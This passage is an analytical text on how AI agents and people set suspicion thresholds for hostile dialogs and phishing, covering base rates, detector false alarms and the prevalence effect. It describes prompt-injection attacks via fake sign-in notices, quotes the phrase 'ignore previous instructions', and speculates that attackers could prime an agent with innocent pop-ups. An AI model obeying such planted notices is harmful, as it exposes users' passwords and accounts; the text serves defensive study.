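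The cost of a false alarm should include the chance that it leads the user to switch the protection off. In the middle row of the table, protection saves about 6,800 units over 10,000 dialogs compared with accepting everything. A false alarm that makes a user switch it off for that long therefore adds about 6,800 units of cost. If even one false alarm in 6,800 has this effect, the average cost of a false alarm doubles. The agent would raise about 1,600 false alarms over those 10,000 dialogs.

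The deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to work, has to supply the ratio because most of the information needed to set it is not visible on the screen. A screenshot of a sign-in page does not show whether the account holds twenty euros or a company's payroll, or whether anyone is awake to answer a question. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* for models that process untrusted text. A single ratio for a whole deployment is still crude, since closing a cookie banner and typing a password put very different things at risk. The deployer may also have the wrong incentives. A company that loses customers over interruptions but does not pay for their stolen passwords will tend to set the ratio too low for its customers.

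### How far to trust an alarm

Among 100,000 dialogs, 100 would be attacks, and the agent at the middle setting would catch 84 of them. It would also flag about 15,900 of the 99,900 legitimate dialogs, so only about one alarm in 190 would be real. If half the dialogs in a test set were attacks, 84 of every 100 alarms would be real at the same threshold. The agent's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in both cases, but its precision, the share of alarms that are real, differs because it also depends on how common attacks are.

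The same problem arises in intrusion detection, where software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 in every 100,000 records are hostile. Even if the detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Changing the hit rate has much less effect. Cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what such a detector can do.

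Detectors for AI agents have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on synthetic records. One caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, much like Agent A. Those rates imply that 80% of its alarms were real on the test set, which was about half attacks. If one session in 50 were an attack, 7.6% of its alarms would be real, and at one in 1,000, only 0.4% would be. A second detector caught fewer attacks, 68%, but flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions, so at one attack in 50 its alarms would be three times as likely to be real.

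The choice of harmless cases matters about as much. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. With one attack in every 50 sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard ones. A precision figure therefore needs a description of the harmless cases as well as a base rate.

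*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on how to test defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, does this for one detector, whose precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests running checks only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. An agent could, for example, look most closely at dialogs that ask for a password or a payment and ignore most cookie banners. This helps only if attackers concentrate on those dialogs.

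A threshold can be right even when precision is low. In the middle row, 189 false alarms for each real one are acceptable because a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. But the calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm and that somebody acts on the real one. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and other plants which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An agent that rejects dialogs by itself does not have this problem, but if it passes its suspicions to a user who has already dismissed 189 of them, the user will probably dismiss the real one too. An attacker can exploit this. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the time to try to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are likely to be lax if it goes off.

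*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. These policies set how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting on it. Waiting suits a network that an intruder may probe for days. It is less useful when an agent is about to type a password, though the agent can use the pause to look for another clue.

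### False alarms over a whole task

An agent with a low false alarm rate per dialog can still interrupt most long tasks. If it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate dialogs and meets 50 of them in a task, its chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it would interrupt about 92% of such tasks. To interrupt no more than one task in ten, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per dialog. At that rate, an agent with a d′ of 2 would catch only about a fifth of attacks, and catching 84% would require a d′ of nearly 3.9.

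False alarm rates around 5% occur in practice. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7% with all its defences in place, or roughly one in 18 legitimate retrievals of outside text. If each task involved 50 independent retrievals, 95% of tasks would have at least one false alarm.

Independence here means that a false alarm on one dialog doesn't change the chance of a false alarm on the next. An agent's false alarms probably aren't independent. If a shop's cookie banner confuses an agent on the first page, the same banner will probably confuse it again on the tenth. In the extreme case, where the agent flags either all 50 dialogs in a task or none, a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt only 5% of tasks. The 92% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and most real agents should interrupt fewer tasks.

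*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a partial check. Liu carried out the correct tool calls for 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email and banking, with no attack and no AI model involved. This produced 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 per task. Liu ran detectors on them and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The third column below shows how often tasks would be blocked if outputs were flagged independently and every task had the average number of outputs.

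| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked if errors were independent | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

For the two ProtectAI detectors, assuming that false alarms are independent predicts well how many tasks are blocked. For Prompt Guard 1, the same assumption predicts too many blocked tasks, which suggests that its false alarms cluster in certain tasks, although some of the gap arises because tasks differ in length. In both cases, false alarms on a few outputs were enough to block many tasks. These tasks are short and have text outputs, so they provide little evidence of how errors would cluster over 50 dialogs on a screen.

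The risk of missing an attack also grows with the number of attacks. If an agent catches 84% of attacks and faces three in one task, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, again assuming independence. An attacker can therefore improve the odds by showing the agent several different notices.

### How common hostile dialogs are

No published study appears to have measured what share of the dialogs agents meet are hostile. The nearest measurement is of written instructions on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages collected by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in October 2025. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

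The rate for dialogs could be much higher or lower than that figure. Many of the instructions come from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away from their content, and only 13 of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed across all their sources try to extract secrets. About 70% are in places that a browser never displays, such as page headers and comments, so an agent that works from screenshots would not see them. On the other hand, the search was for known phrases, and a fake session notice need not contain any of them. The crawl also under-represents pages behind a login, and it would miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

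The base-rate problem also affects the measurement. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches in the crawl were real injections. Google scanned Common Crawl for the same purpose in 2026 and reports an overwhelming number of false positives, many from research papers and security articles that discuss prompt injection.

The rate also varies by site. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. Even among popular domains, though, rates were higher for shopping sites and job listings and lower for banks and airlines. An agent could reasonably be more suspicious of a dialog on an obscure shopping site than of one on its user's banking site, provided that the site really is the bank's.

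In a simulation, Kaivanto assumes that one in 250 emails that pass the spam filter is a targeted attack. Even an accurate count of phishing emails would be a weak guide to dialogs, because an attacker can email anyone, while a planted dialog has to be on a page that the agent visits.

This uncertainty greatly affects the threshold. With a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 1,000, an agent with the best threshold catches 84% of attacks if one dialog in 1,000 is hostile. If the true rate is one in 100,000, an agent with the best threshold catches about 10% and flags one legitimate dialog in 2,000. Catching 84% would then be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost 100,000 times as much as a false suspicion. A deployer who does not know the rate to within a factor of 100 cannot calculate a precise threshold, but can still use the formula to find which combinations of rate and cost would justify a given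 one.

The formula also treats the base rate as fixed, but attackers can change it. If agents became very trusting because attacks were rare, fake notices would succeed more often and attackers would plant more of them. A threshold that was right last year may therefore be too high now, so an operator should keep counting attacks after setting it.

### When people do the weighing

People who judge emails do not calculate β*, and Kaivanto's model describes how their thresholds might differ from the optimum. It replaces expected cost with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and feel less than twice as bad when a loss doubles.

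Only the last of these moves the threshold in the version that Kaivanto simulates. Every outcome of judging an email is a cost of some size, so the extra weight on losses multiplies everything equally and cancels out. The distortion of probabilities cancels too, because Kaivanto uses a simplified form of it that is a straight line between impossible and certain. With the more usual curved form it does not cancel, and there may be more than one best threshold. What remains is the shrinking sensitivity to large losses, which raises each cost to the power 0.88:

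β = [(1 − p)/p] · (C_FP^0.88 − C_TN^0.88) / (C_FN^0.88 − C_TP^0.88)

Kaivanto sets the cost of a false alarm (C_FP) at 0.25, of accepting a genuine email (C_TN) at 0, of missing an attack (C_FN) at 20 and of catching one (C_TP) at 0.5. After subtracting the cost of the correct decision in each case, a miss is 78 times as costly as a false alarm, but to the employee it feels only about 45 times as costly. The employee therefore demands more evidence before suspecting an email. Kaivanto calls this threshold "more conservative", which here means more trusting.

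In the simulation, 100 employees with a d′ of 3 each receive one targeted email a week for three weeks. Anyone who falls for one recognises the later ones. Employees who minimise expected cost miss about 5% of the attacks, and on average 14.0 of the 100 fall for one. Those who follow prospect theory miss about 7%, and on average 19.7 fall for one. In a third version, an attack has a 5% chance of matching its targets' weaknesses so well that their d′ drops to 0.5. The average rises to 23.9. More than 30 employees fall for an attack in 13% of the campaigns, compared with 0.5% without such attacks.

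Beliefs about the base rate had a larger effect. The employees in these runs expected one email in 50 to be an attack, five times the true rate of one in 250. When Kaivanto had them expect the true rate, all 100 employees fell for the attack in 27% of the campaigns. When they expected one in 25, almost no campaign caught 20 or more of them. Kaivanto infers that an organisation is safer if its employees overestimate the danger, and warns that a better spam filter may make them less careful by making attacks rarer. This warning is consistent with experiments in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

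But the simulation counts only successful attacks, so greater suspicion can only improve the result. A fair comparison would also count the genuine emails that employees reject or report. Kaivanto chose the costs and other settings partly to make the differences between the versions easy to see, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

The same distortion could affect a deployer who sets an agent's cost ratio by intuition. If a loss 1,000 times as large feels only about 440 times as bad, then in the example with a d′ of 2 and one attack in 1,000, the deployer would choose a threshold that catches 72% of attacks instead of 84%. The agent would also flag 8% of legitimate dialogs instead of 16%, which might look like an improvement to anyone who saw only complaints about false alarms. Estimating both costs in hours or money before choosing the threshold would at least let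 other people check the ratio.

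## What rarity does to human judgement: the prevalence effect in phishing

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where someone looks for an object, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, among distractors. Half the images in a typical laboratory search contain a target, compared with well under 1% in cancer screening and airport security. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

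Fewer targets mean fewer misses in total, but an observer whose sensitivity and threshold stayed the same would miss the same share of targets at any base rate. Rarity must therefore change how people search or decide.

### Threshold, sensitivity or giving up early

Suppose a baggage screener catches 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags while weapons are common. Weapons then become rare, and the hit rate falls to 70%. If the screener only demands more evidence before flagging a bag, the false alarm rate must also fall, to about 0.8%, and d′, which measures how well the screener tells weapons from harmless objects, stays at 2.9. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ has dropped to 2.2, so the screener has become worse at telling them apart.

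After 50 harmless bags, a screener may also spend less time searching the next one, and will miss even an easily recognisable weapon if they never look at the corner where it lies. In the leading account, the dual threshold model, rarity shifts two separate thresholds. One sets how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and the other sets how long the person looks before answering "no".

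*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence for both parts of this model. When targets are rare, hit rates and false alarm rates both fall, as expected if people demand more evidence. People also answer "no" faster and look at fewer objects.

The right remedy for the prevalence effect depends on its cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. That looks much more like a lower threshold for reporting a target than better searching. Slower responses may still help somewhat, since Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the threshold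 shift.

### The 2026 meta-analysis and the role of feedback

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target, most often 2% to 5%, with one in which about half did.

Rarity had an average effect of −1.80 on the threshold, c (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that c was higher when targets were rare, so people were less ready to report one. The effect is measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores, so it is large compared with the ordinary differences between people, but it does not mean that c itself moved by 1.80. The effect on sensitivity was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is compatible with no change.

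The shift was larger, by 0.97, in studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. The interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the direction of this difference is more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "no" was the right answer, which teaches people to keep giving it. Feedback summarised after a block of trials had no clear effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

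Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In some experiments, people who sorted images one at a time began to include more borderline cases in a category when it became rarer. In tasks closer to real work, such as spotting road hazards or identifying abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the shift toward "no" but did not reliably reverse it. Expertise gave no clear protection, as radiologists and security officers across the meta-analysis shifted about as much as novices.

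Email users get little feedback on their judgements, and that feedback may be lopsided. A supplier will probably follow up if someone deletes a genuine invoice, but a person who opens a malicious attachment may never find out. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in settings where feedback is scarce.

Missing results may also have inflated the average. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are more likely to explain this pattern. Either way, the shift is probably real, but −1.80 is a poor estimate of its size in any particular job.

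### Experiments with email

Someone judging an email, unlike someone searching a suitcase, can see the whole message and has to decide what it is. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether the prevalence effect also occurs with email. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and the attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. According to *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article from the security company Kaspersky, the attacks were malicious attachments and the participants were 33 students. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so it dropped about as much between 5% and 1% as between 20% and 5%. At 1%, though, each person saw only three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% result comes from about 33 decisions.

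In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) asked people to classify emails as legitimate or not. In the prevalence experiment, according to a review in *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, 54 people each judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. Low prevalence reduced sensitivity, which is not the usual result in visual search. Participants performed poorly throughout, detecting phishing at close to chance, yet they were overconfident and rated the task as easy.

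Wei (2023) found no prevalence effect in a master's thesis at San José State University, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*. To improve on earlier experiments, Wei used real emails, and more of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Miss rates, sensitivity and threshold did not differ significantly between the groups.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Sawyer and Hancock's participants encountered the attacks while doing clerical work. Wei asked people to find phishing emails, which puts them on guard from the start, so they may keep looking even after 99 genuine messages. Experimenters can also set expectations directly, as Canfield and colleagues did when they told some participants in their phishing experiments the base rate. Feedback could also contribute, since the meta-analysis suggests that the threshold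 should shift more when participants are told whether each answer was right than when they get no feedback.

Time pressure and the length of the session matter too. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 people watch lists of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when an entry at the top matched one below. They gave no feedback during the main task. People detected 72% of the matches when 5% of updates contained one, and 83% when 20% did. Almost all of the difference came from the faster display:

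| Updates per minute | Detected when 5% of updates had a match | Detected when 20% did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 89% |
| 16 | 56% | 77% |

With only six people in each cell, this interaction fell just short of statistical significance. Detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour, then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes. A short or unhurried email experiment could therefore find no prevalence effect even if one occurs over a long working day. Sarno and Neider also varied workload and found that a heavier load lowered accuracy when half the emails were phishing.

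The range of prevalence may also explain Wei's result. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. Their studies had gaps of 25 to 48 points, while Wei's largest was 19, so a linear relationship would predict a much smaller shift for Wei. But if people respond to odds, as an ideal observer would, Wei's drop from 20% to 1% is a big change. It cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about 25, compared with 49 for the drop from 50% to 2% that is common in visual search. Sawyer and Hancock's logarithmic pattern fits a response to odds, but it comes from three prevalence rates and a small sample.

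The drop in sensitivity that Sarno and Neider found has several possible explanations. People who expect little phishing may skim their emails, which would leave them with less evidence, as quitting a search early does. A shift in threshold alone could also look like lower sensitivity, but only if genuine emails vary more than phishing emails in how suspicious they look. The drop could also be due to chance, because with five phishing emails per person, one lucky guess changes a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points.

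Sawyer and Hancock's result agrees with the much larger literature on visual search. Wei's null result is too weak to overturn it, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. People probably miss a larger share of phishing when it is rare, but how much larger is unknown. The email experiments also do not show whether the cause is a higher threshold or less careful reading.

### When becoming more trusting is the right response

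Missing a larger share of rare attacks sounds like a failure, but it can be the best policy, because the best threshold rises as attacks become rarer. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these rates:

| Share of emails that are attacks | Attacks caught, equal costs | Genuine emails flagged, equal costs | Attacks caught, a miss costs 99 times as much | Genuine emails flagged, a miss costs 99 times as much |
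|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 99.95% | 90% |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 97% | 43% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 84% | 16% |

If misses and false alarms count equally and one email in 100 is an attack, the ideal observer misses 90% of attacks. People in search experiments probably adjust to rarity less than that. Someone who misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of non-targets at 50% prevalence would make the fewest errors at 2% prevalence by missing about 59% of targets. Caruso and colleagues cite miss rates of 30% to 40%, well below 59%.

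An ideal observer catches a smaller share of attacks as they become rarer, even when a miss is very harmful, so becoming more trusting is a mistake only when it goes too far for what is at stake. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, but an employee uses the threshold that would be best if the two were equally harmful. Over 10,000 emails with 100 attacks, the employee would miss about 90 attacks and raise about five false alarms, for a total harm of roughly 8,900 units, counting each false alarm as one. The right threshold would miss about 16 attacks and raise nearly 1,600 false alarms, for a total of about 3,100.

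An employee could easily drift toward the equal-cost threshold, because being right about as many emails as possible is a natural aim and each genuine email they trust seems to confirm the habit. Telling employees that phishing is rare could make this worse unless they also learn how much harm a miss would do.

### Better filters and patient attackers

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. They suggest that trust in the technology may add to the effect, since someone who believes that the filter catches everything has little reason to check.

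Filters can still help despite this effect. Suppose 200 attacks arrive among 800 genuine emails, and people set their threshold as in the equal-cost columns above. They miss 38% of the attacks, so 76 succeed. If a filter removes 192 of the 200, attacks make up about 1% of the inbox. People now miss 90% of the remaining eight, so about seven succeed. The filter has cut attacks by 96% and successful attacks by about 91%, so it protects people slightly less well than its catch rate suggests. It could increase the number of successful attacks only if people had previously missed fewer than 4% of the 200, because only eight now reach them.

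Email filters are likely to make the remaining attacks more convincing as well as rarer, because they remove the obvious fakes first. Experiments on prevalence try to separate these effects, but employees face both at once. If a larger share of the phishing emails that got through succeeded after a company installed a new filter, it would be unclear how much of the increase was due to rarity.

An attacker could try to exploit the effect by attacking rarely, which Sawyer and Hancock call hacking the human operator instead of the algorithmic defence. In the example, an attack succeeds 38% of the time when attacks are common and 90% of the time when they are rare, but 200 attempts at 38% still produce far more successes than eight at 90%. Attacking rarely mainly helps an attacker who needs to avoid any failure, for instance because the first report to the security team would end the campaign.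 It also works only if that attacker sends most of the phishing the victim sees, because one gang's restraint hardly changes the victim's expectations if a dozen others keep sending emails.

An easier way to make attacks rare would be to flood a monitoring team with harmless events, which lowers the share of events that are hostile and makes events appear faster. Sawyer and colleagues found the lowest detection rate when events came fast and few of them were signals, and they warn that network defenders are vulnerable to this kind of deception.

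Defenders can make phishing seem more common, without adding real danger, by sending employees occasional simulated phishing emails. Kaspersky, which sells such training, recommends this. If the simulations work like the bursts of frequent targets in visual search, they will also lead people to reject more genuine emails.

### What carries over to agents

An agent with fixed weights that sees each dialog in a fresh session cannot become more trusting after a run of harmless ones. If a better filter makes attacks rarer, that rarity does not make the agent more likely to miss the ones that get through, so the feedback loop should not operate between training runs. The attacks that get through may still be the most convincing fakes.

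Training could set an agent's expectations, however, and there is a human parallel. In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) trained nearly 600 people on 40 emails each, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The share of phishing clearly affected how far people's thresholds moved between tests before and after training, and those who saw the most phishing became the most suspicious. Sensitivity did not change reliably with the share, and taking away a point for each wrong answer made no significant difference to thresholds or sensitivity.

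Prevalence also affects detectors that output probabilities. Suppose a detector was trained on a set in which half the dialogs are attacks, and its probabilities are accurate for that set. It gives a sign-in notice a 90% chance of being hostile, or odds of 9 to 1. Where only one dialog in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence justifies odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1%. Unless someone corrects for the difference, the detector will behave as though attacks were as common as in training.

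The same may hold for the agents themselves, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. Their training mixes ordinary web tasks, where almost every dialog is harmless, with safety exercises in which a pop-up may nearly always be an attack, so the combined effect is hard to predict. Developers could measure it by training copies of one agent with different shares of hostile dialogs and testing them all on the same set. The finding on trial-by-trial feedback suggests also checking the effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results during training. If nearly all the dialogs in that training are genuine, the rewards might teach the model to accept dialogs in general.

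Retraining could also bring the filter loop back. If a developer retrained an agent on records of its past work, the filter would already have removed most attacks from those records. The new version might learn that dialogs are almost always safe, and each improvement to the filter would strengthen that lesson. Unlike an employee, who becomes more trusting gradually, every copy of the agent would change at once when the developer released the update.

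An agent may also base its expectations on what it has just seen in the same session. Laubrock found that telling a language model how common a signal was shifted its threshold. An agent that has closed 30 harmless cookie banners has seen only examples, not a stated rate. If those examples have a similar effect, an attacker who controls a page could show several innocent pop-ups before the hostile one. This too is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by showing an agent the same planted notice early in some sessions and late in others.

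## How people set their suspicion, and what training changes

How suspicious people are depends on how rare attacks are, what they think is at stake, how confident they are, and which warning signs they have learned to look for. Many employers train staff to spot phishing, but it is hard to tell whether the training helps people separate fraudulent emails from real ones or only makes them warier of all email.

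### Judging an email and deciding what to do with it

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, describe an experiment whose first results they published in 2016. They recruited 152 people online, showed them a cartoon about phishing and asked them to check an invented office worker's inbox, which held 19 phishing emails and 19 legitimate ones. Participants said whether each email was phishing and what they would do with it, such as click the link, reply, delete it or report it as spam. They also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences would be if the email was phishing and they fell for it.

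On average, participants recognised 56% of the phishing emails and wrongly called 23% of the legitimate ones phishing. These averages give a d′ of about 0.9, roughly half that of Agents A and B, and a c of about +0.3. If phishing and legitimate emails were equally common and both kinds of error equally harmful, the best c would be 0, so people were somewhat too trusting even by that standard.

Participants were more cautious when choosing what to do with an email than when judging whether it was phishing. *Gone phishin'* (2016), an article from Carnegie Mellon University about the experiment, reports that they left about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked. People can doubt an email enough to leave its link alone without being ready to call it a fraud. If participants told phishing from legitimate emails equally well in both tasks, avoiding 75% of the phishing emails implies that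 they would also avoid about 41% of the legitimate ones. If they discriminated less well when choosing an action, they would avoid even more. Some of this avoidance would not be suspicion, since people also ignore emails that don't interest them. Asking an agent whether a dialog is hostile may likewise give a different answer from watching what it clicks.

The researchers told some participants what share of the emails were phishing, but this made no clear difference. The order of the two questions also made no clear difference, nor did asking each participant only one of them in a second experiment. Laubrock's language models, by contrast, shifted their thresholds a lot when the prompt included how common the signal was. People who know they are in a phishing test may already expect many phishing emails, in which case they would learn little from the stated rate.

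The inbox also contained two emails to catch inattentive participants. One asked readers to mark it as phishing, and the other asked them to mark it as not phishing. So many participants marked the second one as phishing that the researchers dropped it from the analysis. Participants apparently, and sensibly, distrusted an email that asked them to treat it as legitimate.

### Confidence and consequences

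Participants judged emails correctly only 67% of the time, though their average confidence was 85%. When they were 90–99% confident about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. The hardest phishing email fooled about 85% of them, yet average confidence was between 80% and 90% for every email. A defence that relies on people asking for help when they feel unsure will therefore miss many of the most convincing phishing emails. More confident people were somewhat better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, but they were also more inclined to treat an email as legitimate.

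People who expected worse consequences from phishing were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. This shift is in the direction given by the formula for the best threshold. It helped them on phishing emails but hurt them on legitimate ones, which Canfield and colleagues attribute to a general bias toward seeing phishing. Canfield reports in *Gone phishin'* that some participants caught the vast majority of phishing emails only because they suspected everything, a more extreme version of Agent B's strategy.

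It is less clear whether these scores predict what happens on people's own computers. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the task to members of a research panel who had agreed to run monitoring software at home. The 98 participants recognised 59% of the phishing emails and wrongly suspected 26% of the legitimate ones, so their d′ was again about 0.9. Their scores were consistent with the security habits they reported, but had no relationship to the malicious software, web addresses or files that the monitoring found.

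The test may still measure something useful. About 90% of the computers had at least one malicious file, leaving very few clean ones for comparison. People can also pick up malicious files without misjudging an email, and those who had installed more software were more likely to have them. In the 2019 reanalysis, people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were a little less likely to have malicious files, but this is weak evidence because only nine computers were clean.

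Spear phishing uses facts about the recipient's job or contacts to make emails harder to judge. In an online inbox simulation that compared it with ordinary phishing, people judged only 40% of the spear-phishing emails correctly. Targeting moved the average phishing email closer to the legitimate ones without changing how much the emails varied, so the equal-width formulas for d′ and c worked well. This makes the estimates from email more credible, though the formulas may not work as well for dialogs.

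### Cues that produce both errors

Phishing training usually teaches warning signs such as urgent language, but legitimate emails contain them too. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of these signs in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. With help from ChatGPT, they wrote pairs of emails for an invented company, one phishing and one legitimate, with the same topic and a similar tone. Thirty people learned nine warning signs, took a short quiz and judged all the emails without feedback. The researchers analysed 146 emails after removing confusing items.

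Participants recognised 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the legitimate ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 and a threshold (c) of about +0.3. Their threshold was close to that of Canfield's participants, but their sensitivity was twice as high. The training may have helped, or these emails may have been easier, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

Winokur and colleagues then counted how many of six cues each email contained. Each additional cue cut the odds that a participant would accept a legitimate email by about 32%. Their model implies that each additional cue raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46%.

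At the average accuracies, adding the same three cues to every email would raise the hit rate from 75% to about 90% and the false alarm rate from 11% to about 28%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.9, so the extra cues would act like a lower threshold. People would become more suspicious of every email but no better at telling the emails apart.

A cue helps people discriminate only if it is more common in phishing, and the six cues differ a lot in this respect:

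| Cue | Legitimate emails with it | Phishing emails with it | Times as common in phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 25% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Link | 52% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Generic greeting | 46% | 61% | 1.3 |
| External sender | 18% | 74% | 4.1 |
| Request for personal information | 6% | 32% | 4.9 |
| Urgent language | 10% | 62% | 6.0 |

Someone who learned to reject every email with an attachment would turn away about the same share of malicious and legitimate emails. Someone who rejected urgent emails instead would do much better in this study, but would still turn away one legitimate email in ten. The researchers partly controlled how common each cue was, so these ratios may not hold in a real inbox.

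Suspicion also seemed to vary with the topic. Participants caught 88% of phishing emails about surveys and prizes but accepted 78% of the legitimate ones. For emails about building access and security, they caught 42% of the phishing emails and accepted 87% of the legitimate ones. These figures come from two to four emails of each kind, and differences between topics were not statistically significant overall.

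In *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018), about 150 psychology students sorted 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails on behalf of a PhD student, choosing whether to keep each email, trash it or seek more information. They kept 26% of the phishing emails and trashed 22% of the genuine ones. Students who did better on phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones (correlation −0.29), which is what differences in threshold would produce. Those with higher verbal reasoning scores did better on both, which looks more like a difference in sensitivity.

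Kleitman and colleagues also profiled the four genuine emails that students distrusted most. Three contained a suspicious-looking web address, three addressed the recipient vaguely, and one was only 15 words long. But the known warning signs did not explain the worst mistakes very well. The four phishing emails that fooled the most students had about three warning signs each, compared with about two in the four genuine emails. All four phishing emails were aimed at a particular group, but so were three of the genuine ones. Eight emails are too few to settle what made the difference, but they show that counting warning signs can mislead.

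Students chose to seek more information for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. About 17% of the methods they described for doing so were potentially dangerous, such as replying to the sender or clicking the link. Seeking more information helps only if the attacker does not control the source.

### Caution or discrimination

Employers often send staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks, a method known as embedded training. Canfield suggests in *Gone phishin'* that this may not always make people better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones, but probably makes them more cautious. Singh and colleagues' training experiment fits this view, since it shifted people's thresholds for suspicion but did not reliably change their ability to tell the emails apart.

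At one large company, employees assigned to embedded training fell for simulated phishing more often than those who were not. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they fell for one. The page pointed out the signs they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional. This group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the other group, and took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 27% more often.

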